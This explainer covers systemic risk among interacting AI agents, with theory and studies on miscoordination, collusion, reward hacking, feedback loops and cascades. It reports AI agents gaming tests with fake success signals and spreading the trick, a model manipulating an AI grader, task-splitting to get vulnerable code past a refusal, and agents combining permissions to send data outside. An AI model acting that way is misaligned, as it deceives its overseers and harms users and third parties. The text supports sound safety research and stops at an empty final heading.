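# Systemic risk from interacting AI agents

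## What systemic risk from interacting AI agents means

Systemic risk from interacting AI agents is the risk that a system of many AI agents fails because of how the agents affect one another, even if each one works as designed. The subject draws on computer security, economics and the study of complex systems.

In *Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe a simple case. One state uses an AI agent to break into networks, and another uses one to defend them. The attacking agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get past the defences sooner, while the defending agent learns that active defence keeps its network safer than passive defence. Unless people oversee the agents and have a way to de-escalate, the two states can end up in a spiral of cyberattacks with consequences well outside the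 networks.

The case is hypothetical and not based on an experiment, but it illustrates two separate problems. Each agent finds a way to reach its goal that its government may never have wanted, and each agent's move then changes what works best for the other. The agents can respond to each other at machine speed, which leaves officials very little time to intervene.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools, with little or no step-by-step direction. Older autonomous software followed a known set of rules. Today's agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the same input does not always lead to the same output in these agents. The line between an agent and an ordinary AI program is blurry. *Multi-Agent Risks from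 Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, uses "agent" only for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems. In the survey, an agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anybody designed them to work together. Examples include a company's team of coding agents and the shopping agents of a thousand strangers who all want the same concert tickets.

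A shortcut is an action that satisfies the stated instruction or score but defeats its purpose or breaks a limit. In a harmless example from Hammond and colleagues, an assistant asked to find its user a table for dinner books one at every restaurant in town within minutes and leaves the user to cancel the rest later. The user gets dinner, but everyone else finds the restaurants full. If a few more assistants do the same, the others have to book earlier and more widely to get a table at all, which gives the first ones reason to book even earlier.

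At that point the shortcut has become part of a feedback loop, in which an agent's output changes what other agents do, and their actions change the first agent's input. The best-known example is the 2010 flash crash in the US stock market. A loop can dampen a disturbance as well as amplify it, so feedback is not dangerous in itself. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, illustrates the difference with language models that learn from web pages written by language models. The quality of the web can hold steady if people correct the false statements, but if nobody does, each round of training may add more errors to the next.

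A cascade is a chain in which one agent's failure or action triggers the same in others. Unlike a loop, it doesn't have to return to where it started. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, on the security blog Schneier on Security, describes the main risk as cascading effects across millions or billions of agents, and treats one agent doing bad work for its owner as minor.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

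The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where, as Darius and colleagues explain, it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Such a collapse may be improbable, but the risk is systemic because of how much damage it would do.

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning models that serve many different uses. The risk must also have a significant effect on the Union market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, attributes such risks to "particularly high capabilities", though a model can also qualify because of its market reach. Both criteria apply to a model, so one very capable model could pose a systemic risk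 in this sense even with no other agents present.

For interacting agents, systemic risk means the risk that the whole system fails because of how its parts are connected. This is close to the financial meaning, with agents in place of banks, but it can differ from the legal one. Many mediocre agents could together wreck a market even if a regulator had examined each underlying model by itself and found no cause for concern. Hammond and colleagues made a similar criticism in early 2025, writing that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation although those systems would soon interact.

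Darius and colleagues define systemic risk even more broadly, as any event that seriously impairs a system of people and technology, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. Their definition covers both sudden collapse and slow erosion, such as the polarisation they link to ranking algorithms on social media.

### Telling the causes apart

A failure among agents, such as a wave of cancelled orders or a service that stops responding, can have any of three causes. It can look the same from outside whichever cause is behind it, but each cause needs a different repair.

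A single agent may be faulty. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* mentions a prototype that paid too much for eggs. Its owner will trust it less next time, which mostly resolves the problem.

A fault can also appear only when agents interact. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, although neither broke the rules it had learned. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the baseline models differed in training as well as pairing, and two models trained on the same country's rules would be a better control. Still, the gap is wide, and testing each model only with others trained on the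 same rules would have given little warning of these failures.

The remaining cause is correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, data or a signal. For example, a thousand trading agents that run on one model might all sell after reading the same headline, even though none of them is watching the others. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become more common because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so many agents will run on the same few.

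Running the agents in isolation can, in principle, separate the causes. A faulty agent still fails when it runs alone. If all the agents run at the same time but cut off from one another, a correlated failure still appears, while a failure caused by interaction disappears. Real events can combine these causes. If a thousand agents sell on one headline, the price drops and other agents react to the drop, so a correlated failure has started a loop. Fixing any single agent would not help much, so a bank that wanted to guard against this would need both a variety of models and some way to slow the reactions.

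### Sorting the risks

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together to reach it, as with the two drivers. Conflict occurs when agents' goals only partly overlap and they end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others, as in wars and overfished lakes. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically between sellers who act together to keep prices high.

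More capable agents should get better at avoiding miscoordination, because they can communicate with and predict one another. Hammond and colleagues do not expect greater capability to prevent conflict and collusion in the same way, because those problems come from the agents' objectives. Greater capability may even make the outcome worse.

Collusion mainly involves shortcuts. A pricing agent told to raise profit can follow that instruction by settling into high prices alongside its rivals. Conflict also involves loops. In GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In such games, agents often respond to one player taking too much by taking more themselves. Miscoordination matters for fast loops mainly when agents must act in a split second, without time to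 communicate.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that make one or more of these failures more likely. They do not sort the factors into shortcuts and loops, so the last column below is this report's interpretation.

| Risk factor | What it covers | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information that leads to deception or failed bargains | Shortcuts |
| Network effects | Errors that spread along connections; shared models that fail together | Fast loops and cascades |
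| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices that favour undesirable behaviour | Shortcuts |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another and produce runaway or unpredictable behaviour | Fast loops |
| Commitment and trust | Promises that nobody can rely on, or that nobody can call off | Both |
| Emergent agency | Goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack | Shortcuts |
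| Multi-agent security | Attacks by groups of agents, on them and through them | Both |

The survey by Hammond and colleagues deliberately excludes any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. It therefore covers shortcuts that other agents make possible or advantageous, but not an agent cheating on its own test with no other agent involved.

In one experiment, the researchers gave a small language model 120 invented documents which mentioned that certain phrases can manipulate such models, then told it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and got it to return a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried when it expected human scorers. Because the researchers had supplied the trick, the result is weak evidence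 of whether a model would invent one. But it suggests that a second model can create an opportunity for manipulation that a human judge would not.

Dividing a task between AI models can also make harm more likely than if either model worked alone. Hammond and colleagues report work in which one model had the skill for a harmful programming task but refused it, while a weaker model was willing but lacked the skill. Each model alone succeeded in producing vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but splitting the task between them raised the rate to 43%. In this case a human attacker splits the task, and it is an open question how readily agents would do so themselves.

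Destabilising dynamics are the main concern with fast loops. Competition pushes firms towards agents that act much faster than the people who supervise them, so people react too late when something goes wrong. Commitments can also keep people from intervening, because an automatic threat or promise is most believable when no human can stop it. Even people who can override a system may not do so. In 2003 the operators of an automated US missile defence system had one minute to override it but trusted it instead, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard.

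Darius and colleagues regard the work of Hammond and colleagues as the closest to their own, and they group the risks differently. Their study starts from the structure of the interaction, on the assumption that similar structures produce similar effects in a power grid, a market or a welfare office. They arrive at 17 risks in seven categories:

- Communication risks: agents exchange too little, or exchange so much in so opaque a form that nobody can control it.
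- Start-up risks: an early mistake spreads and sticks.
- Limit risks: over time the agents settle into a shared pattern that harms the whole, such as herding.
- Exit risks: agents that have come to distrust the system leave it, and it may collapse without them.
- Coalition-building risks: agents form hostile camps or collude.
- Resource management risks: agents ruin something they share, or divide it unfairly.
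- Complexification risks: smaller problems combine into one that is hard to trace or repair.

The two schemes can classify the same event differently. Hammond and colleagues would put a simultaneous sale by trading agents that share a model under network effects, because they look at why the agents resemble one another. Darius and colleagues focus on where the system ends up, so they would call the sale herding, a limit risk. Speed plays little part in their scheme, and its most useful correction is to show that systemic risk can develop slowly. In their welfare scenario, one government agent wrongly marks a citizen as high-risk, other agencies' agents pick up the mark, and their agreement is soon treated as proof. People have months to intervene but may still not notice the problem.

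Both schemes describe what could happen. Darius and colleagues worked from published cases and two constructed scenarios, and they concede that general patterns remain hard to find and that they have left prevention to others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the survey by Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics in the survey had "not yet emerged". Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that it is early days for agents that interact in the world, but that what researchers are seeing is "a bit concerning". The foundation made its statement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,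 in July 2026.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows if agents have certain goals and react at certain speeds, but observation is needed to establish whether real agents meet those conditions. Laboratory experiments are the best guide to causes because researchers can run a matched control, a copy of the experiment that differs only in the suspected cause. However, they usually involve few agents and an artificial task. Simulations can include more agents, but Hammond and colleagues warn that a simulation must be faithful enough to predict the real world and simple enough to analyse. They also warn that large populations of the most advanced agents cost too much to run, so researchers may have to use smaller models instead.

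Market records come from real trading, but they mostly concern algorithms far simpler than today's agents, and nobody can replay a trading day with one algorithm removed. The attack on Hugging Face involved current agents and real targets, but it is a single event, and researchers would have to try to reproduce it to learn which of its circumstances mattered. Testing safeguards can establish that a limit held against the agents and methods tested, but an agent that finds a new shortcut may still get around it.

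## Theory of shortcuts when many agents pursue different objectives

Agents take shortcuts because people can rarely score what they want. A software company wants programs that work on any input a customer might type. It can't test every input, so it writes a few hundred tests and rewards its coding agent for passing them. The pass rate is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the agent's principal, here the company, wants.

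The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes these shortcuts to a combination of forces. The tests reduce a long list of requirements to one number, and some requirements get lost. Training then amplifies whatever raises that number. Early on, the easiest way to pass more tests is to write better programs, so score and quality rise together. Once only hard problems remain, a program can score as high as a correct one by ending the test run with a success signal before any test has failed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies this trick and two others in coding agents. If the company repairs its tests, further training adapts to the repair.

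According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), earlier researchers agree that the gap between score and quality widens as search pressure increases, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whether or not the agent means to cheat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. If very large errors are extremely rare, pushing the score too far is merely useless. If they are less rare, it can worsen results on the true goal.

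### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take for a proxy to be safe however hard anyone optimises it. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by the average total reward J that each one earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

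A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, even though this proxy ignores the kitchen.

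That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin each day and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. On average, this scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the worse policy now scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two ranks all policies equally. Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly as well as possible does not help. But if the agent has only a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective and still distinguishes between policies, though it may be hard to identify.

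The proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions and follows fixed rules, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The assumption of fixed rules may not hold when other agents are learning, since they change how the environment responds. They can also teach an agent a new trick, which adds to the policies available to it. A proxy that was safe for one agent alone may therefore become hackable when other agents are present.

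Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. One reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever encounter it, and they stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than an ordinary starting policy, such as typical human driving.

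*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) goes further, treating hacking as the stable outcome of any finite evaluation and arguing that more tools raise the risk unless the evaluation grows with them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious, noting that a single number can rank outcomes perfectly well for a particular task. The finite case in Skalse and colleagues supports this more cautious view. The first paper's point about tools still matters for systems of many agents, because each additional agent is in effect another tool.

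### Search and sharing

Suppose a test has a loophole, and each agent that works on the test has a 0.2% chance of finding it. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that all of them miss the loophole is 0.998^1200, or about 9%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 91%.

On average, only 2.4 of the 1,200 agents would find the shortcut on their own. But if one of them posts it in a shared channel, which other agents can read, all 1,200 can learn it.

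Agents that run on the same model are not independent. In the extreme case, exact copies with the same input and no randomness all find the loophole or all miss it, so 1,200 of them search no better than one. Real copies usually fall between this extreme and full independence, because language models choose their words partly at random but share blind spots. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can spot this kind of loophole and that, if it can, each copy finds it 2% of the time. Each copy's overall chance is still 0.2%, but the group's chance is now only 10%.

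| Relation between the 1,200 agents | Chance that at least one finds the loophole | Average number that find it alone | Average number that know it after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91% | 2.4 | about 1,090 |
| Copies with a shared blind spot | 10% | 2.4 | about 120 |
| Exact copies, no randomness | 0.2% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Using a variety of models protects against correlated failure, but it also widens the search for loopholes. When agents share what they find, the loopholes discovered by the most inventive agent spread to the others.

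Knowing a loophole is not the same as using it, and Hu and colleagues derive a condition for when a shortcut spreads. In their model each coding agent looks at k programs that passed the tests, all written by the agent before it. Let x be the small fraction of those programs that cheat. An agent sees one cheating program with a probability of roughly kx, and then copies the trick with probability θ₁. Honest solutions arrive at a rate u₀. The fraction that cheats in the next round is therefore about R times x, where

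R = kθ₁ / u₀.

If R is above 1, the shortcut spreads, and if R is below 1, it dies out. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is about 0.6 when agents can honestly solve 80% of the tasks and 1.25 when they can solve only 40%. Shortcuts should therefore spread mostly on hard tasks, where there are few honest solutions to dilute them. Hu and colleagues saw this kind of growth in one model on hard tasks, when the code it copied included comments justifying the shortcut.

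The formula assumes that agents pick their examples at random and never invent the shortcut themselves. It also holds only while the shortcut is rare, so it can predict whether the shortcut will start to spread, but not how common it will become.

### Steps that are harmless one at a time

A group of agents can break a rule that none of its members was given. For example, a company might let one agent read customer records but not send messages outside, and let another send messages but not read records. If the first agent saves a summary of the records to a shared folder and the second attaches the folder's contents to an external email, customer data leaves the company even though both agents kept to their permissions. Hammond and colleagues warn of a similar pattern, in which agents with limited access each collect harmless information that becomes sensitive when combined.

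*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows mathematically that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. The paper models an agent as a language model that repeatedly sends programs to a computer to run, and defines the agent as unsafe if it ever sends a dangerous one. The result doesn't establish how common unsafe combinations are, but it does mean that a company cannot certify a system just by certifying each agent in it.

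Sometimes agents cause harm only because their combined effect is too large. Manheim's (2018) *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* calls this accidental steering, one of its five modes of multi-agent failure. In one of its models, each agent's contribution helps everyone until the total crosses a threshold, after which it hurts everyone. For example, if a fish stock collapses once the total catch passes 100 tonnes, eight fleets can each take 12 tonnes safely, but a ninth doing the same causes the collapse. Since no fleet can observe the total catch, even fleets that want to cooperate have no obvious way to stay below the limit.

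### Agents that change one another's targets

In Manheim's remaining modes, agents put more direct pressure on each other. In a coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are compatible. Research groups may all want science to advance, but they compete for a fixed amount of grant money, and applying takes time away from their research. Manheim notes that this lost time can outweigh the benefit of the grants.

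In adversarial optimisation, one agent exploits weaknesses in another's model of the world. For example, a trader can buy heavily to start a price rise, wait for other traders' algorithms to buy too, and then sell to them at the higher price. The trades and the price rise are real, but the algorithms misread their cause.

Input spoofing and filtering instead distort the evidence that other agents learn from. A seller may spoof by posting fake reviews, or a trader by placing orders they intend to cancel, so that other agents learn from false signals. Filtering hides true information, as when traders use private venues to keep a sale out of public view.

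The most direct mode is goal co-option, in which an agent gains control of a system that its victim depends on. It can then rewrite the victim's reward, alter its output or change its training data. Manheim cites an attack in which a limited number of wrong labels badly damaged a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

A shortcut can also put pressure on agents it doesn't target. Manheim mentions work on academic research in which scientists competing on the same measure keep finding new ways to weaken statistical standards, which makes anyone who keeps to the old standards look less productive. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they had an AI agent assign coding tasks to four others. Several of the models in the assigning role did not start cheating themselves, but gave tasks more often to a coder that cheated on its tests than to an honest version of the same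 coder.

Manheim supports his failure modes with toy models and examples, not measurements. In 2018 he judged the failures so far "minimally disruptive" and expected more sophisticated agents to produce worse ones. His definition covers only cases where an agent ends up harming its own goal because of what others do, so it leaves out price collusion that benefits every seller and harms only the customers.

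### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Aligning every agent to pursue exactly what its principal wants would remove many shortcuts that cheat the principal. It would do much less to prevent shortcuts that harm other people, since the principal may be happy with those.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use two self-driving cars to study the problem. Each car chooses between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car that has it to itself and nothing if both take it. Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns using the motorway while the other took the beach road, each passenger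 would average 4.

The loss can be far larger. Suppose two agents get 99 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets one more point by grabbing, whatever the other does, so two perfectly aligned and perfectly rational agents end up with 1 each instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such games can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst results, even when the game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

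More surprisingly, having nearly the same goals doesn't help the agents much. Imagine that two agents each name a whole number from 1 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Both want the numbers to be high. But if one names 100, the other does better with 99, which makes 98 the best reply, and so on down to 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents' goals can be arbitrarily close to agreement in games whose only equilibrium is near the worst outcome.

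They therefore separate four things that can vary independently: how well each agent's goals match its principal's, how competently it pursues them, how much the agents' goals agree, and how well the agents cooperate despite their differences. Good outcomes generally need all four. Even aligned agents that cooperate perfectly may weigh the principals' interests unequally, so that one person's gain harms another.

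Individual alignment is still useful. In simulations with randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues found that principals did better as any of the four measures improved, and that in small games alignment mattered more than competence. Their worst cases are possibilities, not forecasts. Hammond and colleagues add that few real conflicts are purely win-or-lose, so agents that can make and keep agreements often have something to gain, though alignment with a principal doesn't provide those agreements.

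### Whether honest agents can offset the dishonest ones

Adding agents raises the chance that one will find a shortcut, but also the chance that one will refuse, check the work or report a problem, so the number of agents alone favours neither side. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a 0.2% chance of reporting a loophole, the chance of at least one report would again be 91%.

Whether refusals stop a shortcut depends partly on how many agents it needs. If one agent can carry it out, almost all agents must refuse to prevent it, since 12 out of 1,200 are still willing when 99% refuse. Refusals stop a plan more easily when it needs ten agents in a row. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, all ten go ahead only about 35% of the time. But an agent can refuse only what it recognises, and when a task is split into harmless-looking steps, each agent may have no reason to object.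 Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same problems.

If agents see only work that a checker has approved, checking lowers R when the checker passes a larger share of genuine solutions than of cheats. The new R is the old one multiplied by the share of cheats passed and divided by the share of genuine solutions passed. If R starts at 1.25, a checker that passes 40% of cheats and 90% of genuine solutions lowers it to about 0.6, and the shortcut dies out. If the checker still passes 40% of cheats but only 30% of genuine solutions, R rises to about 1.7, which is worse than having no checker. This is a practical concern because Hu and colleagues found that even AI reviewers that blocked nearly all cheating also rejected some genuine solutions. Testing also has limits, since Franco and Gershenson prove that a checker who can only run an agent, without reading its code, may in the worst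 case have to go through every situation the agent could face.

An agent seems much less likely to adopt another agent's cheating when it also has an honest solution that works. Hu and colleagues had one agent combine the work of a cheating coder and three honest ones. Cheating almost never reached the final program if at least one honest coder had also passed the tests, but it did much more often if none had.

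Agents also need a way to report faults. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents faulty tests and found that a reporting tool combined with a written policy cut cheating from 23.6% to 5.3% of runs. Agents that reported a fault almost never cheated in the same run, so reporting and cheating look like substitutes for a single agent. The trial used only nine faulty problems, and each agent worked alone. In a group, one agent's report doesn't stop the others unless whoever receives it can close the loophole or halt the work. Other agents can copy a posted shortcut without anyone's approval, so the outcome also depends on whether people act on the report before that happens.

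## Theory of feedback loops that outpace human response

Whether people can step in before a problem spreads depends on how strongly and how often agents react to one another. Loop gain (g) is the factor by which a disturbance changes in one trip round a feedback loop, so the disturbance grows if g is above 1 and fades if g is below 1. Cycle time (τ) is how long one trip takes.

### A textbook for $23 million

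In spring 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen saw two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook, on Amazon, each priced at well over a million dollars. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) traces the prices to two sellers' automatic rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

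Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and had to charge more than profnath because it would need to buy one elsewhere to fill an order. Neither rule had an upper limit.

Together the rules gave a gain of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% per cycle. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight cycles at that gain would bring the price to within $50 of its 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out of the contest by the following week.

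A much smaller markup than Bordeebook's would also have started a spiral. Profnath undercut by only 0.17%, so any markup above roughly that would have pushed the gain past 1. Bordeebook could not have discovered this by testing its rule against a rival with a fixed price.

### How much time people have

After one cycle a disturbance of size x₀ has grown to x₀·g, and after two cycles to x₀·g². A period of length t contains t/τ cycles, so the disturbance at time t is

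x(t) = x₀ · g^(t/τ).

Suppose harm begins when the disturbance reaches a limit L. Setting x(t) equal to L and taking natural logarithms gives the time T that people have to intervene:

T = τ · ln(L/x₀) / ln(g).

At the booksellers' gain of 1.268 per cycle, a price rises a thousandfold in about 29 cycles (ln(1000) / ln(1.268) = 6.91 / 0.237). This takes about 29 days if the sellers reprice once a day, or 29 seconds if they reprice once a second.

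| Gain per cycle | Cycles for a thousandfold rise | One cycle a day | One cycle a minute | One cycle a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 694 | 694 days | 11.6 hours | 11.6 minutes |
| 1.1 | 72 | 72 days | 72 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 1.268 | 29 | 29 days | 29 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 2 | 10 | 10 days | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |

Halving a loop's speed doubles the time available. Raising the limit L helps much less, because L appears only inside a logarithm. In the booksellers' loop, a limit ten times as high would have added fewer than ten cycles.

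The growth law holds only while the gain stays constant. Eventually something runs out, such as buyers, money or agents that have not yet reacted. The law is therefore most useful early on, when the loop is still easy to stop.

A team that takes 5 minutes to notice a problem, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to make the action take effect has a response time of 20 minutes. At one cycle a minute, it has nine minutes to spare in stopping a loop with a gain of 1.268, but it is ten minutes too late to stop one with a gain of 2. At one cycle a second, it is too late to stop any loop in the table.

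A slow loop gives people time to intervene only if someone is watching. At the booksellers' gain, a climb from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 cycles, or seven weeks at one cycle a day. Anyone who had checked the price in the last few weeks of the climb could have seen that something was wrong.

Agents may also make people slower to notice problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents push people towards passive monitoring, which makes their approvals poor evidence of good work. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The paper describes this loop only as a possibility, but if it occurs, people would take longer to notice problems while agents became faster.

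How quickly people can act depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations join under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can switch off its own agents, but on the open internet it may first have to find out whose agents are involved and persuade their owners to stop them. This could take days, even if the fix itself is quick.

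### How cascades grow

For a cascade, let the branching number R be the average number of further agents that each failing agent causes to fail. The condition for a shortcut to spread among coding agents, in the work of Hu and colleagues, used the same kind of number. One failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the cascade, including the first agent, is

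1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each failed agent causes an average of R others to fail, the expected size of a cascade that starts with one failure is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. That is 10 agents when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is 1 or more, the sum diverges and the cascade can spread through the whole network. If each step takes time τ, the number of new failures at time t scales as R^(t/τ), so R plays the same role as the gain in a feedback loop.

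The average size of a cascade can be misleading because sizes vary widely. Suppose the number of failures that each agent causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 0.9. About 41% of cascades then stop at the first agent, but the standard deviation of cascade size is 30, three times the mean of 10. An operator may therefore have seen only small cascades by chance.

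*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies this mathematics to agents that create other agents. It counts only the helpers that receive authority to do something irreversible, such as deploying code. An agent that creates ten helpers but gives that authority to an average of 0.9 has an R of 0.9, however many helpers work in a sealed-off test environment.

Suppose each authorised agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the number of helpers it authorises follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. In Wang's model, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1% when R is 0.9, 1.4% at 1 and 18% at 1.1. When R is above 1, making each agent safer barely helps, because the tree of agents may keep growing until a catastrophe occurs, even if the risk from each agent is tiny. Real trees stop growing when money or computing power runs out, so the model exaggerates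 the risk when R is above 1. Wang's calculations are theoretical and do not estimate how safe deployed agents are.

### Speed, links and shared models

Faster agents shorten the cycle time, and they can also raise R if correction stays slow. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models a network in which an agent that adopts a false claim passes it on until something corrects it. Suppose the agent sends 10 messages an hour, each with a 1% chance of convincing its reader, and a person corrects it after two hours. It has sent 20 messages by then, so R is 0.2. If the agent sends 100 messages an hour and correction still takes two hours, it sends 200 messages and R is 2.

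More links can also raise R. Niu and colleagues connected six copies of the language model grok-4.3, gave one a false claim, and counted how many of its neighbours adopted the claim. They ran 36 tasks on each of three networks.

| Neighbours per agent | Average number that adopted the claim at once | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | one third |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third |
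| 5 | 1.667 | one third |

The claim reached more agents in the denser networks, but the agents were no more gullible. In 12 tasks, Niu and colleagues also let the claim spread until it stopped. It spread to 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours and 33% when each had four or five. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability and followed a rule to switch only if the incoming message had a higher stated reliability. The claim therefore stopped spreading once it had convinced every agent with a weaker source, even though the first step had produced more than one new adopter on average.

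The agents followed this rule in all 420 decisions, so the experiment confirms how links affect exposure but does not measure how easily models fool one another in ordinary work. The result also depends on each link carrying the same amount of traffic. Niu and colleagues prove that adding links leaves R unchanged if each sender instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours and all agents are equally susceptible.

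Removing links also makes it harder for agents to check one another. In one calculation, each agent in a network of 32 is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. It needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. If agents adopt false claims readily enough, every network dense enough to reach that accuracy has an R above 1.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) combines these influences in an approximate formula for how errors change from one round to the next:

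s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t).

Here s lists the level of error in each agent, A records who hears from whom, β measures how readily agents adopt an error, and δ measures how readily they correct one. The identity matrix I carries each agent's uncorrected errors into the next round. If every agent hears from k others, the gain per round is 1 − δ + βk. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, errors grow if each agent hears from four others (a gain of 1.1) and fade if each hears from two (a gain of 0.9).

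In an uneven network, the spectral radius of A (the size of its largest eigenvalue) replaces k. A few highly connected agents can raise it even if most agents have few links. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) similarly puts the boundary between fading and growing false claims at a spectral radius of 1, but its matrix already includes how strongly agents influence one another.

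An operator may be able to estimate these numbers before connecting the agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines the results into a prediction for the whole system. Its experiments support using the method to compare how strongly errors spread in different systems. This could help an operator choose the safer of two designs, but estimating how many minutes remain to respond requires the actual gain.

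Shared models can make the first disturbance larger. If 1,000 agents err together instead of one, x₀ is 1,000 times larger, which leaves 29 fewer cycles of warning in a loop with the booksellers' gain. Sharing a model can also remove the resistant agents that stopped the false claim in the experiment by Niu and colleagues. If there is a 1% chance that all agents share a fatal defect, the total risk in Wang's model cannot fall below 1%, however small R is.

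### Corrections that arrive too late

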